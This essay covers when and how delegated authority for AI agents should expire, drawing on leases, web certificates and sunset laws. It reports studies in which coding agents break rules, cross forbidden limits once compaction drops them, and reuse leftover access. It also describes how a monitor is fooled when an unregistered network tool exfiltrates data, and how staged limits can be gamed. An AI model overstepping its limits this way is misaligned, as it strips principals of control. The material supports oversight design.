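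Coding agents can drift from a standing rule as they complete more tasks. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models twelve programming tasks in a row, with ten runs for each condition. One rule told the agent to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of repeating it, while the code contained comments with arguments that this was insecure. GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run by step 9, but the other two models rarely broke it.

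The models generally broke rules that conflicted with security or privacy more readily than rules that protected security or privacy, though one model did the reverse on privacy. Some principals might welcome the extra security checks, but none had authorised them. The codebases were small, and Saebo and colleagues call their constraints "somewhat contrived".

The latest agents seem to keep to their goals very well. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built browser games over several hours and around a thousand model calls, and none of the configurations drifted from its task. On large projects, one model's adherence to its own first plan fell from 100 percent to 91.4 percent in the last quarter of the work, but nearly all the unplanned work still served the goal. When agents went wrong, they left the plan or broke a rule about how to work.

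An agent's limits seem easier to lose than its goals. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the surrounding software replaces older parts of the record with a summary, a step called *compaction*. The summary may keep the goal and the progress so far but omit what the agent must not do.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this in a simulated workplace. They varied whether the agent was under pressure to finish, whether its summary omitted its limits, and whether a forbidden action was available. The agent always had a permitted way to finish the task. The main experiment covered five models and six kinds of work, with five repeats of each of the eight conditions, for a total of 1,200 runs.

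Agents rarely crossed a limit unless the summary omitted it and the forbidden action was available. When both were true, they crossed it in 55 percent of runs, and in 62 percent when Ying and colleagues tried ten other kinds of work. Restoring the limits brought the rate to zero, even though the forbidden action was still available. In a final test of compaction itself, agents crossed a limit in 87 percent of runs when the summary left it out and never when the summary kept it.

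Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so the 87 percent doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives some idea. In real coding-agent runs, none of the summarising methods tested kept more than 28.6 percent of users' side constraints, though many of those constraints may have had nothing to do with authority. Keeping a separate list of constraints helped considerably.

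Giving an agent current information does not ensure that it will act on it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) documents agents acting on an outdated fact or constraint when they also had the current one, and *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that agents often finished a job after their authority for it had changed. The purchasing agent's limits should therefore be set in the card and the ordering system as well as in its instructions, and an event that ends the grant should take effect there too.

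### Zhang and Zhang's envelope and ceiling

Zhang and Zhang give the job of ending or limiting a grant to the outside monitor that approves protected actions, a program that the agent cannot alter. When the principal issues the grant, it fixes three things:

- The *effect ceiling*, *B*, is the most that the agent may ever do under the grant.
- The initial *active authority*, *P*₀, is the part of the ceiling in force at the start.
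- The *transition envelope* is the list of changes that the grant may survive.

The wholesaler might set the ceiling at $5,000 a week in purchases from approved suppliers and start the agent at $1,000 a week. The grant's envelope might include security patches and new product lines, but not a switch to a different model.

If any change since the grant started falls outside the envelope, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action. It does so even if that action is a routine $50 order, because the agent is no longer the one the firm approved. The principal then has to intervene.

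The ceiling determines how much authority a living grant can carry. As the work proceeds, the software around the agent proposes a level of authority, and the monitor cuts the proposal down:

P = P_proposed ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means keeping only what appears in both sets. If the proposal is $8,000 a week from approved suppliers plus the right to sign leases, the result is $5,000 a week from approved suppliers. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling.

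Authority can be reduced at any time without anyone's permission. Expanding it, or exchanging one power for another, requires whatever evidence the grant specifies. For example, the firm might raise the active limit to $3,000 after fifty orders without a dispute. Zhang and Zhang would not let an agent's authority depend on its own account of what it needs, because an attacker who has tampered with the agent's memory can change that account.

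The evidence has the same problem, because an agent that wants a higher limit, or an attacker steering it, can place fifty easy orders. Zhang and Zhang show that if the agent can produce all the evidence required for every increase, the only limit that holds against an attacker is the ceiling. A lower limit has security value only if raising it requires something the agent cannot produce, such as a manager's signature, an outside audit or a set date arriving. They therefore object to "earned autonomy" schemes in which good performance eventually removes the last limit. The wholesaler should set the ceiling at an amount it could bear to lose, and treat the $1,000 starting limit as protection against ordinary mistakes.

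#### What the theorem proves

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes in the agent cannot extend its protected effects beyond the ceilings that the user issued. The proof is a chain of inclusions:

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

Eff(S, *a*) is what action *a* does when the agent and its surroundings are in state S, and Req(*a*) is what the monitor interprets the action as requesting. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", so the actual effects lie within the request, the request within the active authority, and the active authority within the ceiling.

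The theorem has four assumptions. Every protected effect must pass through the monitor, and the agent must be unable to alter the monitor. All active authority, including any the agent passes to helpers, must stay within a ceiling the user set. Finally, an action must have no effects beyond those the monitor attributes to it.

The last assumption is hard to meet. In one of Zhang and Zhang's examples, a coding agent may run tests on its own machine but may not use the network. The agent's software then gains a network tool, but the monitor doesn't register the change. When the agent sends the test output to an outside server, the monitor treats the request as a local test and allows it. Each repetition sends out more data, so the number of forbidden effects has no limit.

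Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem does not guarantee that an action serves the user's purpose or that permitted actions are harmless in combination. For example, the purchasing agent may be allowed to read one supplier's confidential prices and to email another supplier, and doing both could leak the prices.

The envelope has a similar gap. A permitted software addition and a later permitted settings change might together open a network connection that neither would open alone. Zhang and Zhang leave this problem unsolved. They also acknowledge that a vendor may change a hosted model without the monitor detecting it.

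The theory has not been tested on working agents, so nobody knows how often harmless changes would suspend a grant. A firm could avoid writing an envelope by tying the grant to an exact fingerprint of the software, but then every trivial update would stop the agent. Tying the grant to the list of tools would cause fewer interruptions but miss changes in phase, memory, helpers and safeguards.

### Ending authority when a subgoal is finished

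Some grants of authority should end when the work that justified them is done. Otherwise, permissions accumulate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) that approvals left over from earlier tasks let agents carry out more harmful actions without asking again.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) introduces PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents that withdraws temporary access as soon as its purpose is over. Before the task begins, someone writes a contract listing what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end each temporary grant, and what is always forbidden.

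Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a small programming job. The agent has to carry an optional timeout, a limit on how long a program waits, from one file to another.

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, the test for that file and the command that runs the test.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids them.
3. It requests the second file, which the contract makes available on request. PORTICO issues temporary credentials for reading and editing it.
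4. The agent reads and edits the file.
5. The tests pass, and PORTICO withdraws the credentials.
6. The agent tries to use an old credential again. PORTICO refuses.

The agent may still have the second file's name in its record of the conversation, but it can no longer open the file. To get access back, it needs a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or a new subgoal set by the software that manages the work. PORTICO runs the tests itself, and the agent can't close or extend a grant by saying it has finished.

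Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of withdrawal by comparing PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never took them back. Both versions completed the task within scope in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reuse the temporary access, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the other version permitted them all. In six further cases, the attempted reuse would have written to a file. PORTICO blocked all six forbidden writes, and the other version allowed them.

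The split follows almost directly from the design, since a system that never withdraws access will still accept it later. The tests confirm that the mechanism works, but they do not measure how often agents misuse leftover access outside the laboratory. The samples are small, and Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs of the same task as checks on reproducibility, not as independent evidence.

In the larger trials, the restrictions left more work unfinished. In a set of 37 coding tasks, each run five times, PORTICO finished 161 of 185 runs. A fixed list of permitted tools finished 180, though some of those runs went outside the task's scope. In trials on real software projects, PORTICO finished 31 of 42 runs, while the version without withdrawal finished all 42. Some contracts had closed access too early or provided no way to reopen it. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take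 to write.

If a purchasing contract ends an agent's authority over an order when the firm pays, the agent cannot arrange a return if the goods arrive broken. The authority should end when the warehouse accepts the delivery.

### Six ways to end a grant

| Ending | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Any cause of staleness, eventually | Everything that happens before the date |
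| Number of uses | An agent that acts far more often than expected | One very harmful action; an idle agent that everyone has forgotten |
| Spending cap | Losses that build up over many payments | Promises to pay later; harm with no price, such as a leak |
| Finished task | Access left over from completed work | Continuous work; a job that never finishes |
| Changed agent | A new model, tool or helper | Changes in the market or in the principal's wishes; hidden updates |
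| Disuse | Permissions that nobody needs any more | An agent that is busy doing the wrong thing |

Disuse is the least disruptive of these reasons to end a grant, because few people miss what they have stopped using. Android, Google's phone operating system, automatically resets sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera or location, when the owner has not used an app for a few months. Zhang and Zhang suggest a similar rule for agents, which would remove any part of an agent's active authority that it has not used within a set number of steps. Without such a rule, authority tends to rise to the maximum allowed and stay there, because the evidence that justified an increase remains. The rule reduces the authority an agent typically holds, but not the most it can hold, since the agent can earn back what it lost in the same way as before.

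Disuse is a bad test for emergency powers such as the gas shut-off, which may do nothing for years and still be essential.

Unless a grant ends on a fixed date, something has to detect the event that ends it. A card issuer can track spending and a server can count requests, but no instrument can detect that the purchasing manager has lost confidence in the agent. For changes like this, the principal has to revoke the grant or wait for it to expire.

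### What should end the purchasing agent's grant

The grant should keep its expiry date, however long the firm makes the term, because nothing else in the table would reliably stop an agent that orders every week, never changes and has no one watching it.

A total spending cap adds little to the $5,000 weekly limit. If the wholesaler normally buys $3,000 of stock a week, it spends about $38,600 in ninety days and might set the cap at $45,000. An agent that started ordering the full $5,000 a week after four normal weeks would reach the cap on about day 74, only 16 days before the grant expired. Counting each commitment at its full value against the weekly limit is more useful. The limit would then block a year-long supply contract at $400 a week. The wholesaler can do without the total cap, and also without a limit on the number of orders, since orders vary so much in size.

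A new model, tool or helper should suspend the grant, as should any weakening of the safeguards. The firm cannot see inside the vendor's service, so its contract should require the vendor to give notice before changing the model. The grant's ninety-day term should keep running during a suspension, and the grant should end if nobody approves the changed agent within two weeks. Security patches can go through without new approval, because a manager who has to approve every patch will soon stop reading the requests.

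Trouble with a supplier calls for a smaller response. If an approved supplier changes hands, the firm can remove that supplier and let the agent keep buying from the others. The warehouse's record of returned goods can serve as a trigger, since the agent does not control that record. For instance, if returns pass 5 percent in a week, the weekly limit could fall to $1,000 until the manager has investigated.

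The firm should end the grant if it stops selling the goods or if thirty days pass without an order. If the responsible manager leaves, the firm should suspend the grant until a successor accepts responsibility. An extra allowance for a summer fair should end when the warehouse accepts the last delivery, or on a fixed date if that delivery never comes.

Each additional trigger can also stop a useful agent by mistake. In the earlier example, a mistaken lapse cost $2,000, and the grant had a 10 percent chance of becoming unwanted. Suppose the firm uses five triggers, each with an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm during the term. At least one will go off by mistake in about one term in ten, at an average cost of roughly $190 a term. If the triggers catch half of the unwanted grants early enough to save $10,000 per grant, they save an average of $500 a term. If each trigger instead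 has a 6 percent chance of a false alarm, the average cost rises to about $530, which is more than the triggers save, and the firm would do better with the expiry date alone.

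## How long the term should be

A long term leaves stale authority in use, and a short one takes up the principal's time with renewals. The simple model below, an illustration with invented figures, finds the term at which the two costs together are lowest. It needs three numbers:

- *c* is the cost of one renewal.
- λ is the rate at which grants go stale. A rate of 0.02 a day means that a sound grant has about a 2 percent chance of going stale on any given day.
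- *L* is the loss for each day that a stale grant continues. (In the earlier comparison of lapse and revocation, *L* was the loss from a mistaken lapse.)

If the term is *T* days, renewals cost *c*/*T* a day. A grant that goes stale does so about halfway through its term on average, so it stays stale for about *T*/2 days before the next renewal corrects it. The daily cost is therefore about

c/T + LλT/2

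The first part falls as the term gets longer and the second part rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(λL))

Warehouse managers use a formula of the same form to decide how much stock to order at a time.

Suppose suppliers change their prices and delivery terms often enough that a purchasing agent's instructions go out of date about once in fifty days (λ = 0.02). The agent then overpays by $20 a day (*L*) until the manager corrects the instructions, and each check takes $5 of the manager's time (*c*). The best term is then 5 days.

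| Term | Renewals, per day | Staleness, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $5.00 | $0.20 | $5.20 |
| 2.5 days | $2.00 | $0.49 | $2.49 |
| 5 days | $1.00 | $0.97 | $1.97 |
| 10 days | $0.50 | $1.87 | $2.37 |
| 30 days | $0.17 | $4.96 | $5.13 |

The table uses an exact calculation. The shorter formula would give $6.17 for the thirty-day term because it counts some already stale grants as going stale again. The difference is negligible for short terms.

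Halving or doubling the best term raises the cost by only about a quarter, so the firm can use rough estimates. If its guess for λ is four times too high, the term will be half as long as it should be, and the firm will lose about 50 cents a day.

### When renewals miss the problem

So far every renewal has caught every problem. Suppose instead that a renewal catches staleness only with probability *d*. It then takes 1/*d* renewals on average to catch a problem. The first comes after about half a term and each later one after a full term, so the grant stays stale for *T*(1/*d* − 1/2) days. The daily cost becomes

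c/T + LλT(1/d − 1/2)

If the manager catches one problem in five, *d* is 0.2, and the formula gives a best term of about 1.7 days at a cost of $6 a day. Under this formula, careless renewal triples the cost and makes it best to renew three times as often.

That remedy can backfire, because *d* may fall when renewals become more frequent. For example, a manager may have time for only one proper review every ten days. If the firm asks for one every five days, the manager spends half as long on each and catches half as many problems. A stale grant then lasts 7.5 days on average instead of 5, because each review now misses half the problems. The loss from staleness rises from $2 a day to $3, so the firm is worse off even if the extra reviews cost nothing. If it then put the lower catch rate into the formula, it would shorten the term again and make matters worse.

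The shortest useful term is therefore the shortest one that lets the reviewer do the job properly. Surapani and colleagues warn that asking people to reauthorize agents too often leads to fatigue and broad "remember my approval" grants, which would remove the expiry.

### What changes without the other assumptions

The model assumes that a grant is as likely to go stale on its tenth day as on its first. If grants tend to go stale at predictable times, they should expire at those times. For example, if all the wholesaler's supplier contracts end on 31 December, the grant should expire that day so that the agent's instructions are updated when they most need it.

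It also assumes losses build up day by day. If a stale agent has a 0.1 percent chance each day of leaking confidential prices, and a leak would cost $50,000, that adds an average of $50 a day to *L* and shortens the best term from 5 days to about 2.7. But an average is a poor guide to a loss the firm could not survive. The leak may come on the first stale day, before any practical term ends, so the firm should rely mainly on limiting what the agent can read and send.

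The most important assumption here is that lapses do no harm. In the earlier example, the risk of a mistaken lapse cost the firm about $100 at each expiry. The firm should add this to the $5 renewal cost, and the formula then gives a term of about 23 days. Short terms are cheap only where renewal is reliable or a mistaken lapse is easy to repair.

### Gray and Cheriton's leases

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) analyzes a similar trade-off in a network of workstations that keep copies of files from a central server. The copies save time, but somebody may change a file on the server while a workstation is still reading the old version.

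Their solution was a *lease*, a promise by the server that for a fixed term nobody will change the file without the leaseholder's approval. With a ten-second term it works like this:

1. A workstation fetches a file and receives a lease on it.
2. For the next ten seconds, it can read its own copy without contacting the server.
3. To read the file after that, it has to extend the lease. If the file has changed, it receives the new version.
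4. If somebody wants to change the file while leases are running, the server asks each leaseholder for approval or waits for the leases to expire.

A crashed workstation cannot approve a change, but the person making the change waits at most ten seconds, because the workstation's lease expires by then. If leases never expired, the server would have to either wait for the workstation to recover or make the change and risk leaving the workstation with an outdated copy.

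Gray and Cheriton counted the messages needed to keep the copies up to date. Suppose that *N* workstations each read a file *R* times a second and change it *W* times a second, and that *S* of them hold copies when a change occurs. For a shared file, the server handles about

2NR/(1 + Rt) + NSW

of these messages a second, where *t* is the part of the term that the workstation can use. Extending a lease takes two messages, which cover the read that prompted the extension and about *Rt* later ones. The other part of the formula counts requests for approval, and a longer term does not reduce it.

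On the measured system, *R* was 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second lease covered between nine and ten reads and cut the messages to about 10 percent of their number without leases. Without leases, those messages made up 30 percent of the server's traffic, so total traffic fell by 27 percent. This was only 4.5 percent above the level with leases that never expire. A longer term would therefore have saved little more traffic, and it would have made everyone wait longer after a crash.

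A very short lease on a file turned out to be worse than none. Some of the term passes while the lease travels across the network, and the workstation has to subtract more to allow for differences between clocks. If nothing is left, the workstation gains no time to read the file, but anyone who wants to change the file still has to deal with the lease. Similarly, a purchasing grant would be useless if it expired before a supplier could confirm an order.

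The measurements came from one workstation recompiling a program, and the results for shared files are calculations. Gray and Cheriton also calculated that on a slower network, where each renewal takes longer, ten-second leases would make responses 10.1 percent slower than leases without expiry, and thirty-second leases 3.6 percent slower. The case for a longer term is stronger when renewal takes longer, as in the model.

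The comparison between file leases and grants to AI agents is limited. A leased file stays the same until the leaseholder approves a change or the lease expires, so a long lease can delay changes. A long grant to an agent instead risks mistakes, because a supplier can change hands before the wholesaler's grant expires. Gray and Cheriton mention a looser arrangement that is closer to the agent's situation, the internet's Domain Name System, which turns website names into network addresses. Its entries carry a lifetime but can change before it ends.

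### Why web certificates keep getting shorter

A web certificate ties a website's name to a cryptographic key, so a browser can check that it has reached the real site. The issuer first confirms that the applicant controls the name. *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2024) calls a certificate a "cached attestation", a stored copy of a statement that was true when the issuer checked it. If the name is later sold or the key is stolen, the previous owner or the thief can still have a valid certificate.

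The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the maximum lifetime of a certificate. Its first rules allowed 60 months. The limit was 398 days until March 2026 and is now 200. According to DigiCert, an issuer, it will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) adopted this schedule. Issuers voted 25 to none in favour, with five abstentions, and all four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it.

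One reason the ballot gives is that the facts behind a certificate become less reliable with time. Another is that revocation works badly. A browser has to ask an outside service whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, and the answer may come late or not at all. Issuers also don't always revoke certificates when the rules require it. A browser can read the expiry date in the certificate itself, without asking an outside service. Issuers can leave revocation information out of certificates that last up to seven days, as Ristić explains in *Bulletproof TLS Guide*.

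These reasons applied just as well when certificates lasted five years. The cost of renewal has changed most since then. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that this nonprofit issuer chose ninety days when it started in 2015 because that was short enough to encourage website owners to automate renewal but long enough for them to renew by hand. Automation is now common, and the default will fall to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days a year later. In the model, the best term depends on the square root of *c*. If 398 days and 47 days were each the best term in their time, and nothing else had changed, the cost of a renewal would have fallen about 72-fold, which is believable if a script now does work that used to take an administrator an afternoon.

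The Forum is also shortening the time for which an issuer may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the name, from 398 days to 10 by 2029. Let's Encrypt is going further, and by 2028 will reuse a check for only seven hours. If the Forum's limit stayed at 398 days, an owner could renew a 47-day certificate eight times based on one check, and the renewals would catch almost nothing. The same problem arises if the purchasing manager renews the agent's grant every month based on the same January report.

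Short terms need a margin for error. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) recommends renewing about two-thirds of the way through the term and setting up alerts for failed renewals. Some programs renew after a fixed 60 days, which would be too late for a 45-day certificate. According to a reply in the community forum thread *Why the intermediate jump to 64 day certs*, the intermediate 64-day stage gives users of these programs more time to change them.

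Some of the burden of shorter terms falls on people who don't set them. Feisty Duck, a publisher of security guides, reports that public logs of certificates had trouble handling the load before certificate lifetimes fell, and that three logs malfunctioned and shut down in one month. Owners of old equipment that cannot renew certificates automatically may have to replace it.

### Terms in use

| Grant | Usual or maximum term | What a renewal takes | What it can detect |
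|---|---|---|---|
| File lease | About 10 seconds | Two network messages | A changed file |
| Access token | Minutes to hours | An automatic request | A closed account or a changed policy |
| Web certificate | 200 days, falling to 47 in 2029 | An automatic check of the name | A site that has changed hands |
| Company director | Usually one year | A shareholders' meeting | Lost confidence |
| US army funding | Two years at most | An act of Congress | A change in what the country needs |

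Differences in renewal cost explain much of this range. If renewing an access token costs a hundredth of a cent and the purchasing agent's other figures stay the same, the best term is about half an hour. A legislature might spend $5 million worth of effort renewing a law. If the law has a 5 percent chance of going stale each year and would then do $10 million of harm a year, the best term is about four and a half years.

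Renewals that take little work usually involve less checking. A server that renews a token every half hour can confirm that the account is open, but it won't detect that a supplier has started shipping inferior goods. The half-hour term calculated from the model therefore applies only to problems that the automatic check can catch. Problems that need a person's judgement require a separate, longer term, based on what that person's time costs.

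### Terms that outlast the model or the manager

If a vendor replaces its model every six months, about half of all ninety-day grants will span a model change, and every one-year grant will. The triggers described earlier can suspend a grant if somebody detects the change. Triggers also justify a somewhat longer term. If they immediately catch half of the changes that make a grant stale, the rate of uncaught changes halves, and the best term rises from 5 days to about 7. It should not rise much further, because expiry is the only protection against changes that nobody detects.

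A grant can also last longer than the person who gave it stays in the job. If purchasing managers stay for two years, at least two successors will inherit a five-year grant they didn't choose. A principal can avoid this by setting the grant to expire soon after the handover, once the new manager knows enough to judge it.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that every delegation to an agent must have a finite term. Long-lived authority then consists of a series of short grants, with a record of each renewal. This limits how long an attacker who takes over an agent can use its authority. But if a program renews the grants without a fresh check, the attacker may keep receiving new ones.

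*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) combines a long term with a short one for agents that run unattended on a schedule. The owner signs a standing delegation that specifies the agent, the limits of its authority, how often it runs and a fixed expiry date. The agent cannot act on this delegation directly. Before each run, the software looks up the owner's current policy and issues a short-lived credential for that run alone. If the owner lowers the agent's spending limit, the new limit applies from the next run, without anyone renewing the standing delegation.

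The proposal has no test results yet. In principle it suits the purchasing agent well, because each term deals with a different risk. The short one limits how long a stolen credential can be used and brings in new rules quickly. When the long one ends, a person must decide whether the firm still wants the agent. If the owner leaves without changing the policy, only the expiry of the long term will stop the agent.

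### Staggered dates

A firm that installs thirty agents on 1 January, each with a thirty-day term, gives its manager thirty reviews to do on the same day. The manager will probably hurry through them, and if the manager is ill that day, all thirty agents stop at once. Spreading the expiry dates over the month leaves one review a day.

Staggering works less well for grants that can go stale for the same reason. If ten of the agents run on the same vendor's model and that model changes, much of what a manager learns by investigating the change for one agent will apply to the other nine. Gray and Cheriton likewise recommend extending all of a workstation's leases in a single request, which reduces the work per renewal. The firm could give those ten agents one expiry date and spread out the rest. It should still record a separate decision for each agent, since a single approval for all ten makes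 it easy to renew one that nobody needs.

Terms can vary in length. Gray and Cheriton suggest that a file server set the length of each lease according to how often people read and change the file, and grant no lease on a file that many users keep changing. For AI agents, Tomašev and colleagues argue that permissions in high-stakes fields such as healthcare should adapt to the level of risk. A firm should therefore not give all its agents thirty-day terms just because that is the software's default.

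### Short first terms

When the wholesaler first installs its agent, it doesn't know how quickly the grant will become outdated. It can start with a short term and lengthen it as the record improves.

Under the model, the term should lengthen slowly as the firm goes longer without a problem. Suppose the firm initially guesses that there will be one problem in fifty days, and gives this guess the same weight as fifty days of experience. After 150 days without a problem, the estimate falls to one in 200 days, and the best term rises from 5 days to 10. Doubling the term again, to 20 days, would take 750 days in total without a problem. The term should lengthen no faster than careful reviews can justify.

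A clean record means little if the reviews are poor at catching problems. If each review has a 20 percent chance of catching a problem, five in a row will all miss a persistent problem about a third of the time. The record should also come from something the agent cannot influence, as should the evidence for raising a spending limit. If the vendor replaces the model, the firm should go back to the short first term, because the record describes the old model.

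The term also needs an upper limit, however good the agent's record is. Without a limit, an agent that behaved well for several years could end up with a grant so long that, by the time it expired, nobody at the firm would remember giving it.

### A term for the purchasing agent

The five-day term is based on small, frequent problems that a quick check can fix. The earlier comparison of lapse and revocation dealt with a rarer and more serious problem, an agent that the firm no longer wants.

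With the figures from that comparison, and its $20,000 loss spread evenly over ninety days, the model gives a term of about 32 days. The daily cost is roughly $12, compared with more than $18 for the ninety-day term used so far. The wholesaler should let the grant lapse every month unless the manager renews it after a full review, and start each review around day 20. During the first few months, while the firm is still learning how the agent behaves, a two-week term would be safer if the manager has time for the extra reviews.

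The five-day check of prices and delivery terms should be only a reminder, because missing it costs the firm about $20 a day, while stopping the agent by mistake costs $2,000.

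## Making renewal a real decision

A monthly term protects the wholesaler only if the purchasing manager would refuse to renew an agent the firm no longer wants. The firm can make such a refusal more likely by settling in advance who decides, who gathers the evidence, what the evidence must show, what the manager can do besides renew or refuse, and what record to keep. These choices are easier to make before anyone depends on the agent.

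### Designing the decision

Whoever decides on renewal should lose something if a bad grant continues, and should gain nothing from renewal itself. This rules out the vendor. It also makes the manager who persuaded the firm to buy the agent a poor judge of its first renewal, because refusing would look like admitting a mistake. Officials who can extend their own powers have an even stronger conflict of this kind. The person deciding also needs a workable alternative, since few people would refuse to renew an agent if the warehouse would run out of stock the next day.

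Someone other than the agent should gather the evidence. The purchasing agent writes its own order log, so a fault that makes it place an order twice may also make it log the order only once. Parliaments have a similar problem when a government supplies the information for renewing its own powers. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) examines how parliaments renew counter-terrorism and pandemic laws. Renewal debates can be short and poorly attended, and members may have little good information. One remedy the paper proposes is an independent reviewer who reports to the legislature before it decides.

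Legislatures can still ignore an independent report. Some American states require a *sunrise review*, which examines a proposed regulation, such as a new occupational licence, before the legislature adopts it. The Institute for Justice's *Too Many Licenses* (2022) counted 273 licences that reviewers had not recommended. Legislatures enacted 84 of them anyway, on average eight years after the review, by which time many of the people who had read it had probably left.

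The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. If the manager renews unless somebody reports a problem, an agent that nobody has examined will always be renewed. The manager should instead have to state what the firm would lose without the agent and what evidence shows that it has kept to its limits. If the file doesn't contain the information to support both answers, the grant should lapse.

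When the only options are to renew or refuse, sensible people renew flawed grants. Suppose the manager finds the agent overpaying one supplier by $500 a month. Stopping the agent would cost the firm $2,000 in disruption, so renewing for another month is cheaper than refusing. But if the manager can remove that supplier from the approved list and renew the rest, the firm avoids both losses. The manager should therefore be able to narrow the grant, shorten its term or attach conditions. To be enforceable, a condition needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

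The record should state the decision, the evidence behind it, and any doubts, so that a successor can check whether last month's doubts were justified. It should also include refusals, so that the next manager can tell when a vendor presents a proposal that was already refused.

### The Texas procedure

Texas has one of the most elaborate renewal procedures of any government. The legislature created it in 1977, and the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes how it works. State law gives most agencies an expiry date, typically twelve years after their last renewal. The Commission, which reviews the agencies, has ten legislators and two members of the public. No one regulated by an agency under review can serve as a public member.

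The current round, which covers 16 entities due in 2027, follows these steps:

1. Each agency had to submit a report on its own performance, measured against criteria in the statute, before 1 September 2025.
2. The commission's staff check the agency's report, consult the state auditor and budget officials, and invite comments from the public. These comments stay confidential, so licence-holders can criticise the agency that regulates them. The staff then publish their own report.
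3. The commission holds a public hearing, where the agency responds and anyone may testify. It votes on its recommendations at a second meeting.
4. The commission has a bill drafted to carry out its recommendations, which may include continuing the agency.
5. The legislature debates the bill and may change it. It can continue the agency for up to twelve more years.
6. If no bill becomes law, the agency's existence ends on its expiry date, though it may have up to a year to finish its business.

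The agency contributes evidence but does not make the final judgment about it. Reviewers first consider whether the state still needs the agency, then how well it is run. The criteria now include how the agency uses and oversees AI systems.

Since 1977 the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission has carried out 603 reviews. An agency can be counted more than once because it comes back for review at the end of each term. Texas has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and merged or transferred another 54, which together equal 16 percent of the reviews. By about 2013 the commission had counted 37 outright abolitions and 42 transfers, so Texas has abolished only about five more agencies outright in the past dozen years.

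Most of the effect comes from changes to agencies that survive. The commission does not count how many agencies it has changed, but it reports that 80 percent of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. The 2025 round covered 13 entities and led to 100 changes in statute. The commission also gave agencies' managers 106 directives that do not need a legislative vote.

That round also ended the Texas Lottery Commission. The reviewing commission had found that the agency often played a passive role in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. Neither of two bills to continue the agency passed, so it ceased to exist on 1 September 2025. The legislature moved the lottery to the state's licensing department and gave it a new expiry date in 2029. Texas could therefore refuse to renew the agency without giving up its work. This option is useful to any principal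 whose agent performs a necessary task badly.

The legislature sometimes sets a term shorter than twelve years. The Public Utility Commission went through a review in 2023 and is due for another in 2029.

### What sunset laws have achieved

Colorado passed the first modern state sunset law in 1976, and most other states soon followed, but some later abandoned theirs. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose 2015) lists five states that had repealed their laws and three that had never had one. Florida, which it lists separately, dropped its process in 2011, and Rhode Island's had become inactive.

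Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 recent reviews in eleven states. In 104 of them, or 21 percent, the state ended the board or law under review. Ohio accounts for 79 of these, because it reviews large numbers of minor boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio the figure is 11 percent. Alaska, Arizona and Connecticut renewed all 38 boards and laws they reviewed.

Those three states may have had nothing worth ending, or their reviews may have been a formality, and the renewal figures can't show which. In a separate, unscientific sample of 15 reviews, Baugus and Bose found seven renewals with significant changes, five without, two abolitions and one postponement. Counting only terminations would have missed the significant changes made in nearly half of those reviews.

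Baugus and Bose expected to find the trade in donations and favours that Kysar describes, but found only weak circumstantial support for it. They prefer to explain sunset dates as a way for legislatures to control agencies. Once a legislature sets up an agency, the governor runs it, and its policy moves towards what the governor wants, which is a form of mandate drift. The legislature can threaten to cut the budget, but the agency often sits inside a larger department, and nobody believes that legislators will defund the whole department to discipline one agency. A sunset date lets them threaten that agency alone. The Texas senator Carl Parker said that legislators had little chance of getting answers from an agency unless it needed their votes to survive.

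The threat works only if legislatures sometimes carry it out. Texas once let its dental board expire after the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted. But much of the evidence for the theory consists of legislators' statements that sunset reviews make agencies more responsive, and legislators have reason to think well of a process that gives them influence.

Evidence on whether sunset laws save money is mixed. Waller, in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, found that sunset programmes reduce state spending while increasing the services provided. Waller attributes this to closer oversight rather than to closing obsolete agencies. But Baugus and Bose quote a simple comparison from the same thesis, in which spending did not differ significantly between states with and without sunset laws.

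The Texas commission reports savings and revenue gains of $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar of its own funding. Much of this total rests on forecasts. In 2025 the commission estimated net savings of $135 million over five years. Its staff had estimated that changes to one prison rehabilitation programme would save $147 million, so the other changes together would cost money. The evidence for the commission's value comes from the commission itself, and it would not accept such evidence from an agency under review without checking it.

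A recent study by Ryan Quandt and Tanner Jones, which compared American states over about sixty years, reports far larger benefits. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt writes that adopting sunset provisions was associated with a 27 percent rise in real economic output per person within ten years, or roughly $9,000. The effect became meaningfully smaller when he and Jones excluded states without a close match, and some groups of adopting states had negative estimates. The summary attached to their data, *An Iridescent Sunset* (2026), gives a rise of 59.8 percent, or $14,000.

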